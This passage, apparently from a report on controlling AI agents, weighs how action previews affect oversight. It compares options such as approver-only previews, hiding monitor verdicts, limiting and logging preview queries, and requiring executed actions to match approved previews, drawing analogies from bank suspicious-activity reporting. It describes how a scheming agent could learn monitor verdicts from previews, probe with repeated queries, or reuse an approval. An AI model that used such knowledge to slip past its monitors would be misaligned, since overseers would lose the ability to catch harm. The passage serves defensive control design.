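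The two sides of the calculation also describe different kinds of preview. In Caper the approver saw the preview first, but the assumed increase of 0.1 makes more sense for an agent that sees the previews itself. If only the approver sees the effects, it may also catch some sabotage, and previews could reduce a scheming agent's chance of success. There would then be no break-even point, because previews would help on both sides.

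The calculation also treats 1,300 small harms as equal to one harm 1,300 times as large. A company may be able to restore 1,300 folders over a few years but may not survive one leak of all its customer records. If many copies of the same model schemed, the damage could happen all at once.

### Options between full previews and none

Who sees a preview clearly matters a great deal, and a company has several ways to control this without turning previews off.

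| Option | Benefit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the agent full previews | The agent can correct its own mistakes | It may also learn state, rules and verdicts that help it scheme |
| Show effects only to the approver | The approver can stop harm that the agent would miss or intend | Commands take longer, and a block still reveals the approver's verdict |
| Show the agent effects but not the monitor's verdict | The agent can correct mistakes without learning directly what the monitor would flag | It gets no warning that the monitor will object |
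| Limit and log questions | Long searches become slower and easier to notice | Honest agents may reach the limit, and someone has to review the log |
| Require the executed action to match the preview | The agent can't get approval for one action and carry out another | The preview has to be repeated if the system changes, and the agent still learns from it |
| Turn previews off | The agent learns nothing from them | Accidents become more likely, and agents may test things with real requests |

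Showing effects only to the approver is the best-supported option, at least for ordinary harm. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a database migration, but the agent's command would also delete three tables. The approver sees in the preview that the database would shrink from 32 KB to 20 KB and blocks the command because of the likely data loss. The agent then makes a backup and runs only the migration script. An agent with its own preview might also have noticed the problem, but the company didn't have to rely on that.

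The approver can still draw the wrong conclusion from a preview. A program whose effects depend on the time or its environment may behave differently in a later run, and files that the agent handles may contain text meant to mislead the approver. Wu and colleagues therefore instruct the approver not to follow instructions it finds in the evidence, and not to assume a command is safe just because the evidence shows no network connection or password read. They haven't tested these instructions against adaptive attackers.

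Hiding only the verdict is harder than it sounds, as banks' suspicious activity reports show. A US bank must report suspicious transactions to the government without telling the people involved. Under FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010), a rule from the Treasury office that receives the reports, a bank can disclose the facts behind a report in a lawsuit, such as an account statement, but not whether it filed a report.

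A bank also has to keep it secret when it has filed no report. Suppose someone in a lawsuit asks for a bank's records on companies A, B and C, and the bank has reported only A. If it hands over records showing that it didn't report B or C but refuses to do the same for A, the refusal reveals that it reported A. A preview likewise has to leave out good verdicts as well as bad ones, so honest agents lose some reassurance.

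FinCEN accepts that an informed reader can sometimes use the facts to guess that a bank probably filed a report. An agent could make similar guesses from a preview of an action's effects. The option also works better with a monitor that flags actions for later review than with an approver, because an agent usually notices when an action is blocked.

Operators could also borrow from bank monitoring to limit and log questions. FFIEC advises banks to restrict access to their monitoring systems and generally to require a compliance officer or senior manager to approve changes. An operator could likewise prevent an agent's account from reading or editing the settings of the agent's monitor. Banks can also add up cash transactions by tax identification number, and a company could use a similar identifier to link all the copies of an agent working for the same user.

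Some bank systems compare a customer with similar customers, and overseers could compare agents the same way to help distinguish a thorough agent from a suspicious one. If most agents preview a database cleanup five times, six previews are unremarkable, but 60 deserve a closer look. Comparing an agent only with its own past is less reliable, because an agent that had previewed too much from the start would look normal. The FFIEC gives banks a similar warning that an account's history can mislead them if its activity has always been unusual for its type.

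Requiring the executed action to match the preview limits how the agent can use what it learns from the preview, but doesn't reduce how much it learns. Terraform's saved plans and Caper both work this way. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a prototype that applies an agent's tool calls to a private copy of the task's data, checks the changed copy, and then decides whether to save it, so any changes it saves are the ones it checked.

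A matching rule also has to prevent an agent from using the same approval twice. Suppose an agent sends an approved payment and the connection fails before it gets a reply. An honest agent may send the payment again, and both payments would match the preview. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) tests this kind of problem with 282 high-risk actions. In some tests, the details of an action change after approval. In others, the agent doesn't know whether its action succeeded, and the researchers measure how often it proposes an equivalent one.

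Matching is easiest when the system can hold back the result until the check is complete. Cordon, Chen and colleagues' system, releases changes only if they fit the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy, and if it can restore the local data. Once a message has left, Cordon can only record it and try to compensate for the effects. When an agent sends a request to an outside service, an approver can ensure that the request exactly matches the preview, but not that the service responds as predicted.
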